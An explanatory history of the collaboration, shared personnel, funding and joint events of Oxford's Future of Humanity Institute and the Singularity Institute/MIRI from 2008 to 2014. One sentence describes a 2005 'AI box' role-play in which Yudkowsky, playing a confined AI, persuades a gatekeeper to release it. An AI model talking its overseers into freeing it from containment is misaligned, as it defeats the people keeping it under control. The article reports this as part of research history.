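# Research collaboration and shared personnel between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, 2008–2014

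## What were the two institutes, and how did they first become connected?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at Oxford University that studied large questions about humanity's future, including what might end it. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked more narrowly on how to make sure that machines more intelligent than people would be good for people. In early 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2008 and 2014 these two small organisations shared authors, staff, events and unpublished drafts. That overlap makes it hard to say which of their ideas about AI began in Oxford and which in California, or how much affiliation with Oxford helped ideas that had started elsewhere.

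### An institute inside Oxford

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to institute lore, Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found the details hazy twenty years later. Only a small part of the gift went to FHI, enough to pay a few people for three years. The Oxford Martin School, created with Martin's money, continued to fund FHI until 2015, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

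In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, one of the first, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that members "felt strongly constrained" to produce papers that were "academically legible", meaning work that an ordinary university department would recognise as research. Outside academics sat on the appointment panels, so the same pressure affected hiring. The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. Bostrom explained why the research was so scattered in an online comment that Sandberg quotes. He wrote that without enough private donors "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this forced the staff into less relevant work.

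In 2008, the AI specialists were at the Singularity Institute in California. AI was already one of the risks that most worried FHI's members, but Sandberg says it was not yet a core part of their academic research. It became one only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

### A nonprofit with private donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that its stated purpose on US tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the founders launched a programming language, Flare, to help build this AI, but they cancelled it in 2003. By 2010 the stated purpose had changed to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and fostering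 a community of researchers.

The Singularity Institute had no university backing. From 2002 to 2005 Yudkowsky lived partly on its research grants. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005, and that winter the technology investor Peter Thiel matched donations to it up to $100,000. Large gifts soon dominated its income. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, found that three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that began in 2006 and made a surplus in 2010.

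In 2011, a Singularity Institute employee commenting on an online comparison of the two organisations wrote that depending on a few rich donors was also a constraint, but did not require anyone to write for journals. The employee said they were glad to work for the more flexible organisation, but granted that FHI's place in Oxford brought it credibility and money, and called FHI's productivity "rather incredible".

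### The ideas they had in common

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could have become. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would therefore count even if nobody died of it. Bostrom was writing about such risks by 2001 and named machine intelligence as one source.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. If people built a machine as good at designing AI as they are, it would design a better one, which would be better at design as well, and so on. This produces an explosion only if the gains from being smarter outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Otherwise, progress slows down no matter how intelligent the machines become.

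Yudkowsky used the term *Friendly AI* for a self-improving AI whose goals remain good for humans. The hard part is keeping those goals intact, because a system that rewrites itself could lose or distort them. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky only realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, would not necessarily follow human morality.

The last of the shared ideas comes from economics and decision theory. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as possible on average. For each action *a* the agent takes every possible outcome *o*, multiplies the probability of that outcome by its number, and adds up the results:

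EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then picks the action with the highest total. For example, an action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 scores 9, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 8. Only these totals affect its choice. Bostrom's 2003 fable of the paperclip maximiser depends on this. If U counts only paperclips, the agent will sacrifice anything else, including people, to get a few more paperclips, even without malice.

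An AI whose utility function leaves out something people care about might go through an intelligence explosion and become too powerful to correct, which would make it an existential risk. Friendly AI was the proposed remedy. People at both institutes took this reasoning seriously before 2008 and had been encountering the same ideas online for years.

### From mailing lists to a group blog

The earliest link between the two institutes was transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close connections between transhumanism and the new AI safety organisations. Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, in the 1990s, and Ough writes that Sandberg was also a member. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity", a strategy for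 creating superhuman AI, to the Extropians mailing list and two others. The Singularity Institute later sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

So Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky belonged to the same small online community before FHI existed. But being on the same busy mailing list is only weak evidence of influence, because it does not show that any of them read the others closely or who persuaded whom.

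A much firmer link came on 20 November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about why people reason badly and how they might do better. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* names the 21 contributors listed on an early version of the site. They included Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Singularity Institute. Shulman and Yudkowsky had already done an "AI box" experiment together in 2005, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded Shulman, playing its gatekeeper, to let it out.

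Hanson was an unpaid research associate at FHI, and at least three other contributors to the blog (Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane) had ties to the institute. Sandberg counts the blog among FHI's outreach work, and FHI seems to have supported it at the start. Through the blog, Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, was writing alongside Oxford philosophers.

Yudkowsky also had his own purpose for the blog. In 2003 he had told another mailing list, SL4, that the Singularity Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The Sequences, a series of posts totaling about a million words that he finished in April 2009, presumably took the place of that book. In November and December 2008, he and Hanson also argued at length on the blog over whether an intelligence explosion was likely to be sudden.

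### Who could claim LessWrong?

In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community site about rationality, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong had received over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010.

Both institutes then listed LessWrong among their achievements. Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the two for donors in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. He described LessWrong as a collaboration but could not work out what FHI had contributed, and counted it for the Singularity Institute alone. A commenter replied that FHI had mainly contributed its endorsement, a link, and Hanson's writing on the older blog. Timelines likewise describes FHI as a sponsor whose direct contributions were minimal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* uses the looser word "affiliate".

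Sotala's decision seems right for LessWrong, which was overwhelmingly Yudkowsky's creation. FHI has a better claim to the blog that came before it, where Yudkowsky found an audience and wrote most of the material. LessWrong also mattered more to the Singularity Institute than to FHI, for which it was one of several outreach projects in 2009. The Singularity Institute, usually abbreviated as SIAI, described the site as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

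### How big were they?

Both institutes were very small. Sotala reports that the Singularity Institute's revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a record of the institute's tax filings, lists its revenue for later years.

| Year | Singularity Institute / MIRI revenue |
| --- | --- |
| 2008 | $426,000 |
| 2009 | $628,000 |
| 2010 | $914,898 |
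| 2011 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 |

The jump in 2012 came partly from one-off sales of assets, which brought in $332,324 that year and $365,806 the next. The institute sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012, which may account for some of this money, but the summary figures do not itemise the sales. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, so not all of the earlier money reached research.

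The usual figure for FHI's budget is about $711,000 for the year from October 2008 to September 2009. It is much less reliable, because it is an estimate by a reader of Sotala's post, not a published total. FHI's annual report listed donations that add up to about £231,000. According to the report, philanthropists provided approximately half of the budget and Martin's school provided the rest. The reader doubled the donations to £462,000 and converted the result into dollars. This assumes that "approximately half" was close to exact, and that FHI budgeted each donation for the year in which it arrived.

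Another commenter put salaries at perhaps £180,000 and could not see where the other £280,000 or so would have gone. Others pointed to university overheads, rent, pensions, travel and conferences. FHI had also underspent before, using only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget in 2006–07. The overall estimate shows only that FHI was probably no poorer than the Singularity Institute in 2008–09.

Both institutes had few staff. The Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009. In its report for 2008–2010, FHI said that Bostrom and Sandberg were its only research staff for half of that period. In February 2011 the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it had four full-time employees, on salaries from about $36,000 to $80,000. One person could make up a quarter or more of an institute's staff, so a single researcher who moved between the two,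 or wrote for both, was a substantial link.

### From Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Singularity Institute agreed to change its name as part of the sale of the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, according to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Singularity University was a separate Bay Area organisation, founded in 2008, that taught people about emerging technology. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

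The word "Singularity" added to the confusion over the similar names because, as Joshua Fox explains in *The Singularity Wars*, it had come to mean different things to different people. Yudkowsky used it for an intelligence explosion, the specific idea of AI improving AI. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who was the driving force behind Singularity University, used it for accelerating change, a broad speeding-up of technology. A person can believe in either one without the other. Fox thought the Summit had always suited Kurzweil's organisation better, since speakers there talked about whatever technology interested them.

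MIRI's announcement (2013) gives another reason for choosing such a bland new name. In the institute's market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI, which had no university affiliation, looked at what universities and established research organisations called themselves, found that the names were nearly always very general, and picked one to match. Its staff added that the name suited a shift towards more technical research.

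## Who worked with both institutes, and who paid them?

Many people were connected with both institutes, but in very different ways. Employees received a salary, and the institute could direct at least some of their work. Research associates had a title and usually earned a living elsewhere. Advisers gave their opinions when asked. Co-authors needed no position at either institute, so a joint paper is good evidence that two people worked together, but not that they had the same employer.

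### What a research associate was

FHI did not pay its research associates, according to its 2008–09 annual report, as cited by a commenter on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala's comparison of the two institutes. The LessWrong Wiki lists Robin Hanson, the philosopher Toby Ord and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković as associates. Another commenter on Sotala's post explained that George Mason University paid Hanson's salary and that an Oxford college where Ord taught paid his. This commenter added that in some cases "the financial flow goes the other way", meaning that an associate gave FHI money, but named no donor or amount, so the evidence for this is weak.

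FHI still spent some money on its associates. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014) contains notes from a conversation with the institute's day-to-day manager. According to the notes, FHI's budget of about £700,000 directly funded 12 staff and "additionally" supported four active research associates. This support probably covered travel, workshops and similar expenses, because the notes group the associate programme with conferences and websites, not with salaries.

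Even people who followed FHI closely could get its job titles wrong. One of Sotala's readers counted Eric Mandelbaum as a former research associate, and another pointed out that FHI had employed him as a postdoc.

The Singularity Institute used "research associate" in much the same way. In December 2012 it announced four new ones. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna, Mihály Barasz worked at Google, and Bill Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the institute from time to time since 2007. The announcement does not mention pay, but the same newsletter lists Barasz as one of eight donors who put up $115,000 to match other people's gifts. Hibbard had just won a $1,000 prize from the institute for a paper on AI safety.

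### Carl Shulman

Carl Shulman was a paid research fellow at the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in November 2011, wrote in an online discussion that the institute had been "paying Carl's salary for years", mostly for strategic research. Because Muehlhauser ran the organisation, his statement is strong evidence that Shulman was paid, even without payroll records.

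The dates of Shulman's work for the Singularity Institute are less certain. He was writing papers for it by 2010, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. In early 2012 he was also director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good through their careers, so he may not have worked for the institute full-time throughout. The institute still called him its researcher in its December 2012 newsletter. His "time as a MIRI research fellow" was over by 27 November 2013, when MIRI announced a report on AI races in *New Paper* (2013), so he left at some point in those eleven months or so.

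It is much harder to say when Shulman became an FHI research associate. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a profile of him that lists the FHI title as current and the MIRI job as past, but gives no start date for either. The staff entries in the Timelines history of FHI cover only research fellows and leaders. The best dated evidence is Beckstead's interview, which names Shulman, Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Dewey and Ó hÉigeartaigh as having made progress on AI risk for FHI. It shows that FHI counted Shulman's work as its own by April 2014, but it does not give his title.

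FHI also counted work from "the last few years", and for much of that time the Singularity Institute in California paid Shulman's salary, so it was in effect paying for part of FHI's output on AI. For example, Shulman worked on the report on AI races with Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom while he was a MIRI fellow, and FHI published it in its own series. He had also written a paper with Sandberg in 2010 and one with Bostrom in 2012.

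### Daniel Dewey and the Tamas fellowship

Daniel Dewey was a research associate of the Singularity Institute before he took a salaried job at FHI as the Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on machine superintelligence and the future of AI. The fellowship was named after the donor who paid for it. On 26 January 2012, Sandberg forwarded the advertisement for the post to the Extropians mailing list, the community from which both institutes had grown (*Oxford*, 2012).

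The fellowship lasted three years and paid between £29,099 and £39,107 a year, or very roughly $46,000 to $61,000. Its holder would study the long-term future of machine intelligence, including its risks and "foundational issues", but would not build AI applications. Applicants could come from computer science, mathematics, philosophy or another field, and had until 27 February to apply. Formally the post belonged to the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed and which shared FHI's offices.

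FHI had advertised a more general fellowship in 2009, according to Moral Machines' *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009). It was for two years, in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy", at £28,839 to £38,757. The later fellowship, which Tamas funded, was on the same university grade and paid less than 1% more, but it lasted a year longer and was devoted to AI.

The money also allowed more freedom in choosing research. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Dewey and Bostrom could "almost entirely focus on what they believe is most important", while institutional funders placed fairly substantial constraints on FHI's other researchers. More than 80% of FHI's budget came from two large projects with industrial and academic funders. Dewey worked at Oxford, but his position was closer to that of a Singularity Institute researcher supported by a private donor.

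Ó hÉigeartaigh put the basic cost of a researcher at about £55,000 a year, which covered salary, rent, pension and an £8,000 infrastructure charge to the university. With travel, conferences and a share of administration, the total was about £77,000. Funding Dewey for three years would therefore have cost about £165,000 to £231,000. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom lists a grant of £225,000 from an unnamed private donor to FHI for 2012–2015, which fits both the dates and the cost. But he also lists a private grant of the same size to the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology for 2011–2013, so either could be Tamas's gift.

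Sandberg's history of FHI dates Dewey's hiring to 2012. According to Beckstead's notes, the money would run until summer 2015, which suggests that the three years began in summer 2012. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) still thanked Dewey among the Singularity Institute's research fellows and associates. He may have kept the earlier title after starting at Oxford, or the thanks may have been for work he had done before he left. The newsletter doesn't show whether the Singularity Institute ever paid him.

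### Stuart Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong probably wrote for FHI before it employed him. FHI published his technical report *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) in 2010, but Sandberg says the institute hired him in 2011, and Timelines gives the month as September. The report lists an oxon.org email address for him, not one at FHI's department. FHI's account of its staffing in 2008–2010 names no researchers besides Bostrom, Sandberg, Mandelbaum and Rebecca Roache. In late September 2011 a commenter on Sotala's post listed Armstrong as one of FHI's three regular researchers, which fits a start that month.

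Armstrong's formal tie to MIRI came later, as far as the evidence goes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2017) gives its date as 2015 and lists Armstrong under both FHI and MIRI. It lists Benjamin Levinstein under FHI alone, so the MIRI affiliation was not just a courtesy to everyone on the paper. The listing does not prove that MIRI paid Armstrong. In December 2012, when Armstrong published with Sotala, the Singularity Institute's newsletter labelled him "FHI" and Sotala "SI". He was already working with the institute's people, but apparently had no position there.

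### Ties to one institute only

Kaj Sotala was Armstrong's counterpart in that project. The Singularity Institute hired him as a full-time research fellow in 2012 and announced the appointment in its September newsletter. He worked from Helsinki rather than from either group's office. He never appears as FHI staff, and his link to Oxford was his work with Armstrong.

Anders Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006 and wrote a paper with Shulman, but no source records him holding a post at the Singularity Institute. His FHI salary was still not secure in 2014, when FHI was applying to a research council for money to cover part of it.

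Robin Hanson was an FHI associate. MIRI published his long public argument with Yudkowsky as an ebook in September 2013, which made him one of its authors but not an employee. George Mason University was still paying him, if the commenter on Sotala's post was right.

According to Timelines, Nick Beckstead was an FHI research fellow from June 2013 to November 2014. When he interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh, he warned readers that he worked for FHI and might go easy on it. He also listed his seat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but no role at MIRI. He and Shulman wrote a blog post together in November 2013. Beckstead believed he was one of the people FHI had wanted to hire a year earlier but could not afford.

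Katja Grace wrote a report for MIRI on progress in algorithms, and Muehlhauser later announced that MIRI had hired her part-time to work on forecasting. She and Shulman joined Overcoming Bias as co-bloggers in 2012, but by then it was Hanson's own blog and not an FHI project. Timelines describes her as affiliated with FHI only in 2017, for a survey of AI researchers.

It is unclear whether Bostrom was formally an adviser to the Singularity Institute. The institute had a board of advisers, which Peter Thiel joined in 2006. Bostrom's CV says he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association but mentions no position at the institute. The omission is weak evidence that he had none, because his list of advisory work is mostly governments and public bodies and ends with "among others". He did write with three people on the institute's payroll, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Shulman. He does not name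 the institute among his funders, but he leaves many private donors anonymous, and some of them may have given to both institutes.

Jaan Tallinn indirectly helped pay for people at both institutes. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 of gifts to the Singularity Institute. He later gave £60,000 to help start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he co-founded. Some of that money covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time at the centre while Ó hÉigeartaigh was also managing FHI.

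### Did researchers visit the other institute?

Both institutes took visitors. FHI said it could accept only a few of the many people who asked, and in its report for 2008–2010 it named three professors: David Chalmers, Michael Oppenheimer and Thomas Homer-Dixon. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute, though Chalmers had taken part in its Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute began a Visiting Fellows Program in 2009, and Sotala counted 27 fellows on its website. He mentions Harvard, Stanford, Yale and Cambridge among their universities, but not Oxford. His list is only a selection, so it could omit an Oxford visitor.

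The recorded trips were for organised events. Yudkowsky spoke at an FHI conference in Oxford in 2008, Armstrong spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012, and Shulman gave a talk in Oxford that December. Timelines also lists a week-long mathematics workshop that MIRI led at FHI in November 2013 and another workshop that FHI hosted in collaboration with MIRI in July 2014. There is no similar record of an individual from either institute staying at the other to do research. Informal stays could easily have gone unreported, and people who already knew each other online had less need of them.

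### How many people did both institutes pay?

| Person | Role at FHI | Role at the Singularity Institute / MIRI | Known payer | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carl Shulman | Research associate, start date unknown | Research fellow until late 2012 or 2013 | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Strong on pay, weak on FHI dates |
| Daniel Dewey | Research fellow from 2012 | Research associate | FHI, with Tamas's gift | Strong on FHI, nothing on earlier pay |
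| Stuart Armstrong | Research fellow from September 2011 | Affiliation on a paper dated 2015 | FHI | Strong on FHI, nothing on MIRI pay |
| Nick Bostrom | Director from 2005 | Co-author, possibly an adviser | Oxford | Strong on FHI, weak on advice |
| Anders Sandberg | Research fellow from January 2006 | Co-author | FHI | Strong |
| Robin Hanson | Research associate | Author of a joint ebook | George Mason University | Strong on role, a comment on pay |
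| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow, June 2013 to November 2014 | None found | FHI | Strong |
| Kaj Sotala | Co-author | Research fellow from 2012 | Singularity Institute / MIRI | Strong |
| Katja Grace | None found before 2015 | Report author, then part-time researcher | MIRI | Strong on the job, weak on its date |

On this evidence, no one received pay from both institutes between 2008 and 2014, either at the same time or at different times. Shulman and Dewey each had a salary from one institute and an unpaid or possibly unpaid title at the other, as did Armstrong by 2015. Dewey is the most likely exception, because the Singularity Institute could have paid him a stipend or a fee before he moved to Oxford without mentioning it in a newsletter. The other six had a position at only one institute, unless Bostrom was also an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

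## Where did the two groups meet?

The two institutes were on different continents, so their people mostly met at conferences and workshops. At least nine events that one institute ran or hosted had a participant from the other, counting a workshop that Stuart Armstrong attended before FHI hired him.

| Date | Event | Host | Who crossed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Singularity Summit, Stanford | Singularity Institute | Bostrom |
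| 17–20 July 2008 | Global Catastrophic Risks conference, Oxford | FHI | Yudkowsky |
| 2009 | Singularity Summit, New York | Singularity Institute | Sandberg, Hanson |
| March 2010 | Decision theory workshop | Singularity Institute | Armstrong |
| 14–17 January 2011 | Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford | FHI | Yudkowsky |
| 13–14 October 2012 | Singularity Summit, San Francisco | Singularity Institute | Armstrong, Hanson |
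| 8–11 December 2012 | AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, Oxford | FHI | Shulman |
| 23–29 November 2013 | MIRI mathematics workshop, Oxford | FHI | Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Barasz |
| July 2014 | MIRIx workshop, Oxford | FHI | Grace |

### The 2008 conference on catastrophes

FHI's Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in July 2008 covered topics including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear terrorism and insurance, and opened with the launch of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky gave two talks, only one of them mainly about AI. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he argued in the first that people facing such risks need to stay in a scientific or engineering frame of mind, and in the second that people may overlook intelligence both as a danger and as a help because it is hard to analyse. Robin Hanson also spoke, on social collapse, four months before he and Yudkowsky began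 their long debate on Overcoming Bias.

AI was a fairly small part of the programme. The summary in the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* lists topics from supernovae to the insurance industry but not AI. The participants took AI more seriously than this summary suggests. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked them to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median guess for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for weapons made by molecular nanotechnology and higher than for all wars combined (4%) or the worst engineered pandemic (2%).

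Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was also 5%. For an engineered pandemic it was 10%, five times their estimate for extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably leave no survivors, though medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly.

This survey is the clearest written result on AI from the conference, but FHI's staff produced it alone. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. Nobody polled the participants beforehand, so the survey cannot show whether Yudkowsky changed any minds.

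### Oxford speakers at the Singularity Summit

The Summit was much bigger and more public. About 25 speakers appeared over two days, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page listing the talks, puts the usual audience at over 800. The 2012 Summit may have been smaller, since MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives an attendance of "over 600".

Bostrom spoke at the first Summit, in 2006, on AI and existential risks. In 2009 Sandberg presented a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. Hanson spoke that year on how society identifies experts. He spoke again in 2012, on what a society of emulated minds would be like, and Armstrong also spoke that year. MIRI lists no FHI speakers in 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2011, so only three members of FHI's staff (Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong) spoke in seven years.

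The other speakers in 2012 included Steven Pinker on violence, Temple Grandin on how people think differently, and Ray Kurzweil on how to create a mind. The BBC, the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Verge* covered the event. An Oxford researcher could reach far more people there than at an academic conference, but had to be entertaining and had little time for technical detail.

Armstrong's 2012 Summit talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, drew frequent laughter from the audience, according to the transcript. He thanked the Singularity Institute for inviting him and presented a study of AI predictions that he and Kaj Sotala had done using the institute's database. The research therefore came before the Summit, which publicized it.

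Armstrong also told the audience that the philosophical argument about AI he found most useful was one he called the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky thesis", after Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Its strong form holds that dangerous behaviour is generic in highly intelligent AI systems. Armstrong called this a massive oversimplification and defended a weaker version, in which many designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. He concluded that the people building such a system should be able to convince moderate sceptics that it is safe.

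He added that he had once felt the thesis was wrong himself. It is unusual for an FHI researcher to say in public that he had moved towards a view associated with Yudkowsky. But he didn't say when he changed his mind, or whether the Singularity Institute had anything to do with it.

### A workshop in 2010 and FHI's first AI conference

The Singularity Institute also held much smaller meetings, including a March 2010 workshop on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. MIRI's *2013 in Review* names Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon as participants, along with about a dozen people who came for part of it.

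The workshop led to a mailing list that was still active at the end of 2013. According to MIRI, much of the recent progress on the kinds of decision theory it cared about had come from the list, mostly through people it did not employ, including Armstrong. This is MIRI's own assessment of a field it had helped to create, but almost four years of regular discussion is a more substantial link than a talk at a Summit.

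FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011 at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus. FHI's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes the event as bridging philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Moshe Looks of Google spoke about what machines might learn from enormous data sets, and Ben Kuipers and Matthew Blaschko reviewed the state of machine perception and learning. *January 2011 Oxford intelligence conference videos online* lists Bostrom's talk as "Superintelligence: The Control Problem".

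Yudkowsky also attended. FHI's conference report, quoted in a comment on *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, describes him and Bostrom discussing the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI. That month he also gave a talk to a local group, the Oxford Transhumanists, on why AI mattered more than other technologies, according to *Audio from Eliezer's talk at the Oxford Transhumanists*.

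Several people from outside both institutes spoke at events on both sides of the Atlantic. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, spoke at the Summit in 2010 and in Oxford about five months later. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had spoken at the 2009 Summit. The institutes drew on the same small pool of people willing to talk publicly about human-level AI, though the programmes don't show whether either introduced a speaker to the other.

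On 16 January FHI polled the participants. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies and an estimated response rate of about 41%, which implies roughly 85 participants, about a tenth of a typical Summit audience. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific work. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

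Many respondents thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both quite likely, so they did not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and that visitors who came as a group probably had similar views. The poll shows what this audience believed, but it is weak evidence about when human-level AI would arrive.

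Conference attendees also received an early draft of the book that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sandberg says the event coincided with the start of FHI's move towards AI as a main research topic. The conference does not seem to have caused that move, because Bostrom had begun the book in 2009.

### December 2012 in Oxford

An annual conference brought together researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence with something like the breadth of a human mind. Its fifth meeting, AGI-12, took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, and was the first in the UK, according to PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*.

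FHI added a second part, AGI Impacts, on 10 and 11 December. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* lists the event's questions, including how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines and what those effects would be. This second part put people who worried about AGI in the same building as people who wanted to make it. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* names four organisers, Armstrong, Bostrom, Sandberg and Vincent Müller, who were all at Oxford.

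Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier were the keynote speakers. The abstract for Omohundro's *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012) begins with near-term systems, such as self-driving vehicles, rapid financial trading and military drones.

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute spoke at the 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference about whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones. Sandberg spoke there about the ethics and impact of emulation, and Armstrong spoke about AI predictions, as he had in San Francisco two months earlier. FHI later released videos of all three talks (*2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*).

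For the Oxford meeting, the Singularity Institute also offered $1,000, which it called the Turing Prize, for the best paper at either conference on how to develop safe architectures or goals for AGI. Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won. The Singularity Institute said the prize was for technical progress as well as raising awareness of the problem. Hibbard was appointed a research associate that month. The prize may have led to the appointment, but the newsletter announcing both doesn't connect them.

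The organisers also arranged for a selection of the AGI Impacts papers to appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The institute expected the issue in 2013, but it came out in 2014. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, wrote one of its papers. The meeting therefore produced a prize and a journal article with authors from both sides, more than any of the Summits is known to have produced for the two institutes.

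### MIRI's workshop at FHI

After selling the Summit, the Singularity Institute turned towards research. In November 2012, as an experiment, four researchers spent a week in Berkeley on one mathematical problem and got a publishable result. The institute, by then called MIRI, followed this model in 2013 and held five research workshops. FHI hosted the November workshop, MIRI's first outside Berkeley.

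MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eleven participants at the Oxford workshop. Armstrong and Daniel Dewey came from FHI, and Yudkowsky from MIRI. Benja Fallenstein, by then at Bristol, and Mihály Barasz of Google had become research associates of the Singularity Institute a year earlier. The other six were Jacob Hilton (Oxford), Ramana Kumar (Cambridge), Catrin Campbell-Moore and Gregory Wheeler (both LMU Munich), Jan Leike (Freiburg) and Bas Steunebrink (IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute). Nine of the eleven worked or studied at European institutions, compared with two of the eight at MIRI's July workshop in Berkeley. Meeting in Oxford evidently made it easier for people based in Europe to come.

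The group worked on three related topics:

- **Logical omniscience.** Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, including those it has not had time to work out. For example, the trillionth digit of pi either is a 7 or isn't, so the theory allows only a probability of 1 or 0. An agent that has not done the calculation would more sensibly say about 1 in 10. The participants looked for reasonable starting probabilities for statements like this.
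- **Probabilistic logic.** This is the attempt to build a formal logic whose sentences have probabilities as well as being true or false.
- **Reflective agents.** These are systems that reason about themselves, for instance to decide whether a modified version of their own code would still be trustworthy.

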